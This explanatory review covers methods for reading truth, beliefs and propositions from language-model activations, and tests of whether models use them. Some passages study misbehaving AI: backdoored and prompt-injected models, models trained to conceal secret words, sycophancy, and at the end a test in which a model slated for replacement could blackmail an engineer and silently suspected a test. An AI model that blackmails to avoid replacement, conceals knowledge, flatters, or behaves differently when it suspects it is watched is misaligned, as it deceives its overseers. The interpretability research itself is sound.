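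The method answers a question by averaging p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, and outputs yes if the result is above 0.5. The losses don't determine which side of the direction is "true", so Burns and colleagues scored both possibilities and kept the better one, which means that accuracy can't fall below 50%. Across ten datasets the method averaged 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for the models' own adjusted answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. When a misleading prompt gave a series of wrongly answered questions first, one model's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the method's rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. On GPT-J, the only model in the study built like today's chatbots to predict the next token, the method reached 61.7%. Levinstein and Herrmann later applied it to simple facts and their negations in another model of this kind and got between 50% and 57%, even though the losses were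 low.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that low losses are very weak evidence that a probe tracks truth. For any property that a question either has or lacks, such as containing an even number of letters, a probe could output p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when the question has the property, and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 when it doesn't. The two numbers always add up to 1 and the smaller is 0, so both losses are zero and the probe satisfies the method's definition of truth as well as any probe could.

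The proof doesn't show that training would find such a probe, or that a linear probe could express it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments on film reviews, where the method normally identifies whether a review is positive. They added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews dropped to 50%, and many of the probes separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. In a more realistic version, they added a statement to each prompt that a character called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, again at random. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion. With a model trained to follow instructions, the effect was this clear only when the prompt repeated the opinion several times.

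These results suggest that, once the subtraction has removed the difference between "Yes" and "No", the method finds whichever remaining difference between the paired texts is most prominent. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) likewise points out that this difference is not guaranteed to be knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues also found that a standard statistical technique, which picks the direction of greatest variation and ignores consistency, made similar predictions.

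Hänni, in a post on the forum LessWrong, proposed requiring the probe to respect more laws of logic. For instance, if a model counts both P and "if P then Q" as true, it should also count Q as true. These extra laws would rule out "Banana", which has no logical structure, but not Alice's opinions if they were coherent. Farquhar and colleagues expect more sophisticated methods to still confuse a model's knowledge with that of a character it simulates. Labels are a better defence, because they exclude any property that differs from truth in the training data.

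### Layers, difficult statements and instructions

Each of these studies focused on one or a few layers. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a linear probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, using statements that take progressively more steps to check.

| Task | Example | Where true and false separate |
|---|---|---|
| F0: one fact | Paris is in France | Early to middle layers, almost perfectly |
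| F1: negated fact | Paris is not in Australia | As F0 |
| F2: two facts | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany | As F0 |
| F3: count over two cities | Exactly two of Paris and Marseille are in France | As F0 |
| F4: count over five cities | Exactly two of five listed cities are in Germany | Late layers, AUROC about 0.8 |
| F5: two counts over six cities | Exactly two are in Germany and one in Greece | Late layers, with much overlap |
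| A1: one operation | 37 + 15 = 52 | Late layers, clearly |
| A2: two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 | Late layers, with much overlap |
| A3: three operations | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 | Late layers, with more overlap |

A probe can classify statements almost perfectly at a layer where it is not detecting truth. From layer 4 onwards, probes trained on F0 were almost perfect on new statements of the same kind. Between layers 4 and 10, however, their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, the complete reversal described in the Oslo example. This reversal disappeared in the middle layers. Poulis and colleagues found that P accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth at layer 7, and G for about 10%. At layer 12 each accounted for about 33%, and after that G dominated. Bürger and colleagues took their measurements at layer 12 of a closely related model, so the two-direction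 picture seems to describe a stage in the processing rather than a fixed feature of the model. Marks and Tegmark had seen signs of the same change. In one of their models, the direction separating true from false statements about cities was opposite to the direction for the negated statements in early layers, at right angles to it somewhat later, and the same after that.

The truth of a statement is harder to read from activations when it depends on counting than when it depends on recall, even when the facts are the same. Statements about two cities cause no difficulty, presumably because the model can check each city without counting. Performance drops with three cities, and adding more makes little difference. A probe trained on F3 scored only 0.57 on F4, whereas one trained on F4 itself scored 0.82. The activations therefore contain some information about whether the count is right, but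 not along the direction that works for simple facts. Similarly, probes trained on arithmetic with two operations stayed below 0.65 on three. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, had found that truth directions carry over well to simple logical variations of a statement and less well to general question-answering tests. Poulis and colleagues suggest that difficulty is part of the reason, but their harder statements are also longer, so length may contribute.

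The truth direction also depends on the instructions in the prompt. When the prompt asked "Is the following correct?" before the statement and ended with "Answer:", the direction for simple facts was almost at right angles to the direction without the question, and at some layers probes trained without the question did much worse. Different wordings of the question gave similar directions. Adding the question could also help. In Llama-3.1-8B, it made probes trained on arithmetic carry over better to simple facts. When Poulis and colleagues kept the question but dropped "Answer", most of the change disappeared. This suggests that a probe placed after "Answer:" may detect the reply the model is about to give. Marks and Tegmark found such activations at the end of their own prompts, where the model's verdict could already be read as the word "true" or "false". Anyone who uses a probe should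 therefore train it on prompts with the same format as those it will be used on.

### One truth direction or many?

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on five kinds of statement: statements true by definition, facts about the world (such as chemistry and geography), logical inferences, facts within fiction ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and descriptions of ethical behaviour. In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four. This is a warning for anyone who wants to read a model's beliefs, because a probe trained on facts about the world can also label a statement true when it is true only in fiction.

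These probes did barely better than chance on two kinds of dishonesty, with an AUROC of about 0.55. One was sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear. Ying and colleagues asked the model science questions, then asked again on behalf of a user who claimed expertise and preferred a particular answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie, but it may not always have been one. A model told that the user has a doctorate in mathematics may have reason to change its estimate, and then there would be no hidden disagreement for a probe to find.

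The other kind came from a prompt that told the model to pretend to be dishonest. True statements then went against what the user expected, and Ying and colleagues labelled them as lies. Under this labelling, a probe for literal truth should have scored close to 0 and a probe for honesty towards the user close to 1, so a score near 0.55 fits neither.

A probe trained on all these kinds of data together did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that there are both general and specialised truth directions. To isolate the specialised ones, they removed the general directions from the activations and trained new probes on what was left. Each new probe worked on the kind of statement it was trained on and hardly at all on others.

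A direction that works for every kind of statement may still not correspond to a single feature. Suppose that geographical statements lie at (1, 0) when true and (−1, 0) when false, and ethical ones at (0, 1) and (0, −1). The direction (1, 1) perfectly separates true from false statements of both kinds, but only because it adds two unrelated features. Ying and colleagues raise this possibility themselves. It matters little for monitoring familiar kinds of statement, but it means that a direction's success on many kinds is weak evidence that it will work on a new one.

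They can predict how well a probe will transfer from the similarity between its direction u and the direction v of a probe trained on the new kind of statement:

similarity = uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu · vᵀΣv)

Σ is the covariance of the activations in the test data. This similarity accounts for 98% of the variation in transfer, while the ordinary cosine, which ignores Σ, accounts for 56%. The formula is equivalent to the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test statements, so it makes sense that a probe succeeds when it agrees with a successful one. A developer can't use the formula to predict whether a lie detector will catch a new kind of lie, because v requires labelled examples of that kind.

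Later training also changes these directions. Probes trained on definitions, facts, logic and fiction scored 0.74 on sycophancy in the 70-billion-parameter model before post-training and 0.62 after it. An old probe may therefore no longer work after a developer retrains the model.

Even among ordinary facts, a single direction misses some of the information about truth. Vicidomini compared a single direction with a probe that could use the whole activation. On 45 pairs of well-known facts, the direction had an AUROC of 0.938 and the probe 0.989. On a mixture of two large datasets, which included many facts the small model probably didn't know, the direction had 0.638 and the probe 0.841. Part of that gap comes from mixing different kinds of material, and part seems to come from facts the model doesn't know.

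### Statements a model has no view on

All these probes classify statements as either true or false, which is a problem when the model has no information about a statement. For example, a two-way probe must label "Velmark is in Norway" true or false, even though Velmark is an invented town. If the score fell just below the cut-off, the model would seem to disbelieve the statement.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, built a probe that classifies statements as true, false or neither. It uses the activations of all a statement's tokens, because the useful signal may not be at the last one. It also uses conformal prediction, which sets the cut-offs from held-out examples so that the probe can give no answer when the evidence is weak. It did better than existing probes on sixteen models and three datasets.

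They also found that truth and falsehood have separate directions in the model's activations, rather than being opposite ends of one line. On a single line, a low score for truth would be a high score for falsehood. With two directions, "Oslo is in Sweden" can score high on falsehood while "Velmark is in Norway" scores low on both. The difference matters for editing and auditing, because adding a fact that a model lacks is a different task from correcting one it has wrong.

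### Which statements are readable?

Researchers can read from a model's activations whether a short statement is true if it concerns facts the model knows well. This includes negated statements and simple combinations of statements. They need labelled training data with both affirmative and negated sentences, a layer in the middle of the model or later, and the same prompt format in training and use. Under those conditions, probes are often more than 90% accurate. Whether the model itself uses the direction a probe finds is a separate question. Predicting whether a model's own answers are correct is a related but separate task.

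The truth of a statement is much harder to read from activations when checking it takes several steps, at least with linear probes at a single token. This doesn't show that models can't check such statements, because Poulis and colleagues tested only models of up to 9 billion parameters and didn't let them work through the steps in writing. Sycophantic answers can be read only with probes trained on examples of sycophancy, and a probe needs a separate output for statements on which the model has no information.

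Truth is hardest to read from activations when a question is disputed or unsolved. There are no labels to train or check a probe, and methods that don't need labels can pick up features other than truth. A probe trained on settled facts may follow what is widely accepted rather than what the model takes to be true, when the two differ. Researchers could test for this last problem with statements that most people get wrong but specialists have settled, provided there is good evidence that the model knows the right answer.

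## Does the model use what a probe finds?

A probe can separate true statements from false ones almost perfectly even if the model never uses the direction the probe reads. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) describes a model that apparently carried information without using it. When the model picked the wrong candidate out of about 50, a linear probe on its last layer still identified the right one 73.9% of the time.

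Researchers use baselines to check how well a probe could perform without information from the model, and interventions to check whether the model's behaviour depends on what the probe detects.

### Random labels

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to label words as nouns, verbs and so on. They then trained the same kinds of probe on a control task, in which every word in the vocabulary was randomly assigned one of 45 labels. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising the label for each word. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

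A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The second probe's high accuracy on the real task is therefore weaker evidence about the language model, because that probe could learn almost any labelling of the words.

Selectivity depends on the representation as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the probes were applied to a model with random weights. Random labels are also of little use for truth probes tested on new statements, because no probe can predict the random label of an unseen statement better than chance. A more useful control targets a particular shortcut. If 70% of the statements about cities were true but only 30% of those about plants, a probe could do fairly well by detecting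 the topic. Shuffling the labels within each topic would preserve this shortcut but remove any other link between statements and labels, so a truth probe should clearly beat a probe trained on the shuffled labels.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies this idea to position in the text, which the probes could also have used to predict the labels. At the layers the study focused on, all 50 probes beat their shuffled controls, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in one model and 0.263 in another.

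### What word vectors already contain

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, used a more demanding baseline. A static word vector is a fixed list of numbers summarising which other words a word tends to occur with. Barenholtz reran published probing studies, replacing the language model's activations for each name with the average of its words' vectors, so no network processed the names.

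In one of the studies, Gurnee and Tegmark had predicted the coordinates of 39,585 places and the years in which 37,539 historical figures died. The measure is R², the share of the variation that the predictions account for, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. For coordinates, static vectors reached 0.50–0.59, compared with 0.88–0.91 for Llama-2 models. For year of death, static vectors reached 0.42–0.57, compared with 0.79–0.84 for the Llama-2 models.

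Even Llama-2's score is weak evidence of an internal map, because always guessing the average position of places in the same country would score 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. A map should also capture positions within a country, such as Bergen being west of Oslo. To test for this, Barenholtz subtracted the country averages from the predicted and true coordinates and correlated the remainders. Llama-2-7B scored 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude, while one set of static vectors scored 0.06 and 0.05. For year of death within centuries, no representation in this comparison scored above 0.12.

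These low scores partly reflect how the probes were trained. A probe trained to minimise its total error will mainly fit the differences between countries. When Barenholtz removed all linear information about countries from Llama-2-7B's activations and trained a new probe on the rest, the correlations within countries rose to 0.55 and 0.53. They fell only to 0.46 and 0.39 when he also removed what static vectors could predict. The activations therefore seem to contain some information about local geography that these static vectors lack.

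Averaged word vectors can't distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas. Barenholtz also tried static entity vectors, which have one vector for each Wikipedia article. These closed most of the gap, with an R² of 0.79 for both coordinates and 0.80 for year of death. On the same items, Llama-2-7B had 0.89 and 0.90 for coordinates and 0.82 for year of death. Llama-2-7B's median error for places was still much lower, at 758 km compared with 2,448 km for the entity vectors. However, the entity vectors had an advantage because Barenholtz supplied the identity of each place or person, which a language model must work out from the name.

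Barenholtz doesn't conclude that language models lack models of the world. Their advantage over static vectors could come from richer word associations or from something different in kind, and these comparisons don't show which. Every representation failed a harder test, which was locating places on a continent missing from the probe's training data, but models larger than Llama-2-7B might do better on it.

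Truth is harder to read from averaged word vectors than location is. The true statements "Oslo is in Norway" and "Stockholm is in Sweden" together contain the same words as the false statements "Oslo is in Sweden" and "Stockholm is in Norway". A linear probe on averaged word vectors must therefore give both pairs the same total score, so it can't rank both true statements above both false ones. A probe that succeeds on balanced statements like these must be using something the model computed by combining the words, though that might be only how often "Oslo" and "Norway" occur together.

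### Erasing what a probe finds

If a model uses a property, removing the property from its activations should change what the model does. Elazar and colleagues developed this test in *Amnesic Probing* (2020). In the simplest version, w is a probe's direction scaled to length 1, and the researcher replaces each activation h with

h′ = h − (w·h)w

With w = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), w·h is 2 and h′ is (0.8, −0.6). The probe's score w·h′ is 0, and every other activation changed in the same way will also score 0. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) lists two further checks. Erasing the property should hurt performance more than erasing the same amount of random information, and putting the property back should restore most of the performance. Elazar and colleagues found that a property can be easy to decode even if the model doesn't use it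 for its main task.

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, show how such a test can go wrong. They trained tiny transformers on strings of nested brackets such as ([{}]), where closing a bracket correctly requires finding the latest one still open. Probes could partly recover how many brackets were open, but erasing this information from the residual stream didn't lower accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Blocking attention to the matching bracket lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with 1 point for blocking a random link. Interventions inside the attention step suggested that the number of open brackets helped determine where the models attended. A model may therefore use a property even when erasing it in one place doesn't lower accuracy.

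The rest of the network may also compensate for an erasure. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when researchers disable one layer, others can compensate, and *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found incomplete and noisy compensation in several models. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) offers an explanation based on four chat models that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53–57% of the margin between the right verdict and the wrong one. Other components counteracted these neurons even in the intact model, roughly in proportion to the neurons' signal.

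Suppose the main neuron adds 10 to the margin and an opposing neuron subtracts 4, leaving 6. If researchers remove the main neuron's signal, the opposing neuron also stops subtracting, so the margin falls by 6 instead of 10. The drop understates the main neuron's contribution, even though no other component has become active to compensate. Ahmad and colleagues tested this by changing the signal gradually. Of the 81 components they examined, 52 behaved like the opposing neuron.

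Erasing parts of a truth probe's direction can show which parts affect the model's answers. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe by Bürger and colleagues in a model instructed to answer incorrectly. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. They ranked the features in two lists, one by weight in the probe and the other by how strongly the model's answer responded to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both. Erasing features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13–27% of the answers, compared with 6% for equally large sets that ranked high only by probe weight and 1% for random sets.

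The gap between shared and probe-only features was smaller on held-out data, at 12.2% for shared features and 8.5% for probe-only ones. In one test, 86 of the 90 flips were from "True" to "False", so the erasure made the model favour "False" rather than making it more honest. The probe picks up something that affects the verdict, but also much that has little effect on it.

### Swapping activations

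Erasing a property tests whether the model's answer depends on it. Activation patching tests whether an activation from another prompt is enough to change the answer. Patching the whole activation at "Oslo" transfers everything the model has computed about the city, so researchers who want to test a single property often swap only one direction. This can produce combinations of properties that never occur naturally.

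Suppose a model's natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 around (0, 0). The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are on its edge. Taking the first entry from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from the centre. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that this kind of swap eventually leaves the natural range for almost any shape, and reports similar shifts with three common intervention methods. The shift is harmless if later layers ignore it. But it may activate a pathway that the model never uses on ordinary text, and the expected answer would then come from that pathway instead of the model's usual mechanism.

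Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such pathways in four models and kept them inactive on every test prompt. They used an optimiser to search for a direction that, when swapped, would change "he" to "she" or the reverse. With the planted pathways that were easiest to detect, 81–100% of the successful swaps worked mainly through those pathways. Measuring how far the altered activation was from natural ones did not distinguish these swaps from the others.

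Such false successes seem rare in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models. But when the search had to avoid the most obvious directions in Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of the successes on a grammar task depended on unusual activity in later layers. Liu and Chen's detector can also miss pathways in which each neuron stays within its normal range. A swap is therefore more convincing when the researchers chose the direction in advance than when an optimiser searched for one that gave the desired answer.

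### Why the best probe may steer badly

Researchers often steer a model with the direction their probe found. A simple example shows why this may work poorly. Suppose the first entry of an activation is a statement's truth (+1 or −1) plus its length, and the second is its length alone. A true statement of length 3 is at (4, 3) and a false one at (2, 3). The best probe is (1, −1), because it subtracts the length and leaves only the truth. But adding (1, −1) to an activation also changes the length it encodes. Adding (2, 0), the difference between the average activations of true and false statements of the same length, changes only the truth.

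Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested directions between these two extremes in three models:

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻), scaled to length 1

Here Σ is the covariance within the two groups and I is the identity matrix. A small λ corrects for variation within the groups, as the best probe does in the example, and a very large λ gives the difference between the two groups' averages. Stronger steering also disrupts the model more, so Sadeghi and Becker compared directions at strengths that changed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount.

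For both truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for probing always differed from the best direction for steering. The best probes had an AUROC of 0.96–0.98, compared with 0.60–0.89 for the difference between the averages. Steering worked best with directions closer to that difference. For truthfulness, the best probe's direction shifted the model's preference for true answers 21–64% as much as the difference between the averages did. For sentiment, the two steered about equally well. These comparisons used steering strengths that caused equal disruption on neutral sentences, which may not cause equal disruption on the task. However, the best probing and steering directions also differed at other strengths and in nearly all the layers tested.

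A failure to steer with a probe's direction is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores the property. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) examined six Pythia models at eight stages of training. Probes were almost perfect from the first stage, but steering along their directions had no detectable effect in 43 of 48 cases, the wrong effect in four and the intended effect in one. Xun concludes that a property becomes readable before it becomes causal. But Xun tried no other directions, so the models may already have used the property, and the probes' directions may have been poor for steering.

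### Do models act on their confidence?

Some of the most detailed causal evidence is about whether a model's confidence in its answer affects its decision to give one. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,000 factual questions with four options each. They measured confidence by the probability of the chosen option, after correcting for overconfidence. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option that let the model decline to answer.

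GPT-4o's confidence in the first round predicted when it would decline to answer in the second. A rise of 10 percentage points in confidence lowered the chance of declining by about 12 percentage points, and confidence predicted declining far better than the question's difficulty or topic did. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or decline when its confidence was about 77%.

To test causation, Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma 3 27B. They averaged its activations over 25 questions on which it strongly preferred its answer to declining, and subtracted the average over 25 on which the preference was weak. It had answered all 50 correctly, so the difference shouldn't reflect accuracy. On new questions, the model declined 28.2% of the time without steering, 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence.

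This shows that the direction strongly affects whether the model answers. But the direction may partly encode a tendency to decline as well as confidence, because Kumaran and colleagues chose the questions by comparing an answer's probability with that of declining. They also estimate that 67% of the effect came from a shift of confidence from declining to the real answers. But the model picks whichever option is most probable, so a shift in those probabilities is nearly the same as a shift in its choice, and the estimate adds little evidence that confidence caused the decision.

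The first-round measurements don't have this problem, because declining was not yet an option, but they show only a correlation. Kumaran and colleagues also told GPT-4o to decline whenever its confidence was below a stated threshold. It declined more often as the threshold rose, and its first-round confidence still helped to predict which questions it would decline. But it followed the rule only loosely. When its confidence was 80%, it already declined half the time at a threshold of about 46%. Together, the experiments make it likely that models use something like confidence when deciding whether to answer. This comes closer to meeting the use criterion for belief than steering alone does, because the model also uses the signal when nobody is steering it.

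### What each test supports

| Test and result | Strongest claim it supports |
|---|---|
| A probe is accurate on new examples | The activations carry information that goes with the property |
| It also beats a control task | The result doesn't come only from memorising or from the shortcut that the control preserves |
| It also beats static vectors | The activations carry more than those vectors' fixed word associations |
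| Erasing the direction does more harm than erasing a random one | The model needs something along that direction for this task |
| Patching the direction changes the answer as expected | What the direction carries is enough to change the answer, by a natural route if the altered activations stay in their normal range |
| Steering changes behaviour more than a random push does | The direction can influence the behaviour |
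| The natural signal predicts behaviour, and changing it has the expected effect | The model probably uses the signal for this task |

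## Can we read which proposition a model is representing?

The truth probes described so far score a sentence that someone supplies, but an auditor often doesn't know which sentence to supply. When a coding agent deletes a file, for example, the auditor wants to know what the model took to be true about that file, and there are too many possibilities to test one by one. Researchers have therefore tried to recover the proposition from the model's activations. Their first methods chose from a fixed list of possible facts. The newest ones produce free English, which makes them more useful but much harder to check.

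### Facts about small worlds

The early work used stories so simple that a computer could keep track of every fact in them. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) studied two older language models, BART and T5, on two kinds of text. TextWorld generates text adventure games in which a player opens chests and picks up keys. Each Alchemy text lists the contents of several beakers and then gives instructions to pour, drain or mix them.

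Li and colleagues asked whether the activations encode the resulting situation, including facts that the text only implies. For example, if a chest holds only a key, "You pick up the key" implies that the chest is now empty. They describe a situation by labelling every proposition true, false or unknown. "The only thing in the chest is an old key" makes "the chest contains the key" true and "the chest contains the apple" false, and leaves it unknown whether anyone has eaten the apple.

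The probe combines two vectors. The first is the model's average activation over the proposition written in English. The second is the same model's average activation over the words in the story that mention the object the proposition is about. A simple classifier then picks the label. The table shows how often every label was right for a single object (or pair of objects) and for the whole situation.

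| Method | Alchemy, one beaker | Alchemy, everything | TextWorld, one object or pair | TextWorld, everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on T5 | 75.5% | 14.3% | 96.9% | 53.8% |
| Probe on a network with random weights | 64.9% | 0.4% | 74.5% | 11.3% |
| Assume that nothing has changed | 62.7% | 0.0% | 74.1% | 9.7% |
| Guess the most common final state | 32.4% | 0.0% | 81.8% | 1.8% |

The trained model's activations contain information about the situation, but the probe recovered a complete set of beakers only about one time in seven.

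To test whether the models used this information, Li and colleagues wrote pairs of Alchemy texts that began with the same beakers, then drained the first beaker in one text and the second in the other. They replaced the first text's activations at the description of the second beaker with the corresponding activations from the second text. The mixture should represent both beakers as empty, although neither text describes that situation. When T5 generated instructions from the mixture, 75% of them made sense with both beakers empty, compared with 38% and 29% for the two original texts.

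In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Probes could recover from its activations which discs lay on which squares. When the researchers altered the activations to flip a disc, the network's predictions shifted towards moves that were legal on the altered board. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that linear probes work much better for "this disc belongs to the player about to move" than for "this disc is black". A researcher who probes for the wrong set of propositions may therefore underestimate what a network represents.

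BART and T5 process the whole input at once, so the activations at a beaker's first description can reflect what happens to it later. In a chatbot, the activations at a token depend only on the text up to that point, so an up-to-date representation would have to be at a later token. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) looked for one in Llama-3.1-70B, using texts about objects in seven boxes, and found that the residual stream at the final token did not encode the contents of all the boxes. The model might still work out what is in one box when asked about it.

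### Who lives where

A list of active concepts can fit more than one proposition. For example, *Oslo*, *Norway* and *in* fit both "Oslo is in Norway" and "Norway is in Oslo". To recover the propositions in "Greg lives in Italy. Ana lives in Peru.", we also have to know which name goes with which country, a difficulty known as the binding problem.

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, build on an earlier finding that activations contain binding vectors, which work like matching tags:

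activation at name k = f(name) + b_k

activation at country k = g(country) + c_k

Here f and g encode the words, while b_k and c_k mark the two words as belonging to pair k. In a toy example, the last entry of each activation is the tag, which is +1 at "Greg" and "Italy" and −1 at "Ana" and "Peru". Multiplying the tags gives 1 for Greg and Italy but −1 for Greg and Peru. Swapping Greg's and Ana's tags should make the model answer that Greg lives in Peru. In real models, swapping binding vectors does switch the pairs.

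Real tags don't occupy one convenient entry, so Feng and colleagues look for a matrix H that picks them out. If a is the activation at a name and a′ the activation at a country, the score aᵀHa′ should be high only when the two belong together. They could have fitted H to labelled pairs, but it would then have captured only the kinds of tag in that dataset. They instead use the model's own answers:

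1. They move both names' tags to the midpoint between them, and do the same for the countries. The model can no longer tell who lives where, so it gives the right country a probability of about 0.5.
2. They add a small vector x to the first name and subtract it from the second, and do the same with a vector y for the countries.
3. They ask where each person lives and average the probabilities of the right answers. This average is F(x, y).

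F should rise above 0.5 only if x and y act as matching tags. H is therefore the second derivative of F, which measures how much the effect of x depends on y:

H = ∂²F/∂x∂y

Feng and colleagues call the complete method a propositional probe. It first uses linear probes to find every name, country, occupation and food in the text, then attaches each country, occupation and food to the name with the highest binding score. They trained it on simple template sentences with a 13-billion-parameter model, and tested it on short stories and Spanish translations that contained the same kinds of facts.

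The probes' score is the Jaccard index, which is the number of propositions in both the decoded set and the correct set, divided by the number in either. If a story contains six facts and the probe gets five right and one wrong, the index is 5/7, or about 0.71. The probes came within 10% of the score from asking the model about the text.

The method infers the relation from the type of word, since countries always go with "lives in" and foods with "likes to eat". If the country probe detected "Italy" in "Greg has never lived in Italy", the output would still be that Greg lives in Italy. Binding matches each person with the right country or food, but a general method would also have to read the relation and the word "never" from the activations.

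The probes are most useful when a model's answers don't match its input. Feng and colleagues created three such situations. In the first, text planted in the input misdirected the model (a prompt injection). In the second, training had given the model a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger. In the third, the questions brought out gender bias. In all three, the decoded propositions matched the input better than the model's answers did. Feng and colleagues suggest that models often represent their input faithfully but fail to express it.

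That suggestion fits other evidence, but it is hard to say where the failure occurs. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) reports that a probe on gpt-oss-20B found the right pairing in 73% of the cases where the model had chosen a wrong one. This doesn't show that the information was lost on the way to the output, and the paper gives a counterexample. Suppose a model always gives answer A a score of 0, and gives B a score of −2 when A is right and −1 when B is right. It always answers A, which has the higher score, but its score for B still shows which answer is right. A probe could therefore be correct on all of the model's errors even though the output scores had lost no information about the right answer.

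They also tried this comparison on a small model, Pythia-1.4B. At the end of its training, a classifier using only the model's scores for the candidate answers did about as well on the model's errors as one using the final activations. But with only 20 training examples per candidate, the test could have missed a moderate difference.

### Asking one model about another's activations

Propositional probes can find only the kinds of fact that researchers have built into them. A verbaliser avoids this limit because it is a language model trained to describe another model's activations or answer questions about them. In 2024 Pan and colleagues introduced LatentQA, which trains such a model on activations paired with questions and answers. For example, the activations might come from a chat in which the assistant is told to talk like a pirate, paired with a question about the assistant's tone.

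Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained verbalisers on a broader mixture of tasks. An activation oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model it examines. Its prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens, and early in the network the software adds the examined activation v to the oracle's own activation h at a placeholder:

h′ = h + |h| · v/|v|

This scales v to the length of h before adding it. For example, if h = (3, 4) and v = (0, 2), their lengths are 5 and 2, so h′ = (3, 4) + 5 × (0, 1) = (3, 9). The oracle then answers as usual. Its roughly one million training examples covered questions about hidden instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and predictions of the words before or after an activation.

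Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models that conceal information. In one test, each of 20 models had learned to give hints about a word, such as "moon", without saying it. The word was absent from the prompt, so the oracle had to get it from the activations. It named the right word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. Another model followed coded instructions without revealing them, and the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52%. The oracle had never received activations from a fine-tuned model during its training, so what it learned generalized beyond its training tasks.

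### A round trip through text

An oracle's training requires questions with known answers, and nobody knows the full content of an arbitrary activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, introduces a method that needs no such answers. It trains two copies of a model together. The verbaliser receives an activation h in place of a word's embedding and writes a short text. The reconstructor receives only this text and outputs a vector ĥ. Training minimises the average of |h − ĥ|², so a text receives a high reward if the reconstructor can recover the activation from it.

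This objective doesn't require readable English. In early experiments, some verbalisers drifted into garbled text even as the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both copies on Claude-written summaries of the text before each activation. During the main training, they penalise the verbaliser for moving far from this starting point. They measure reconstruction by the fraction of variance explained (R²), where 1 is a perfect reconstruction. The initial training on summaries reached about 0.3–0.4, and the finished autoencoders reached 0.6–0.8.

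The resulting explanations helped Anthropic find a fault in its training data. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The explanations mentioned Russian well before anything in the prompt suggested it, as though the model took the user to be a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language.

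Researchers can also test an explanation by editing it. In one experiment, Claude's instructions indicated that even numbers earned a reward, and Claude gave even numbers although the user had asked for an odd one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the explanation, reconstructed activations from both versions, and steered the model with the difference. Claude then gave odd numbers much more often. The edit didn't say to produce odd numbers, so it seems to have changed something the choice depended on. In a similar test, changing a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" worked about half the time.

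### Unspoken awareness of a test

Safety tests are less informative if a model recognises them and behaves better than usual. Models sometimes write that they suspect a test, but they may also represent this without writing it. In one scenario, Claude Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer who plans to replace it is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. In one transcript, Claude declined to blackmail the engineer and expressed no suspicion, but the verbaliser's text included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

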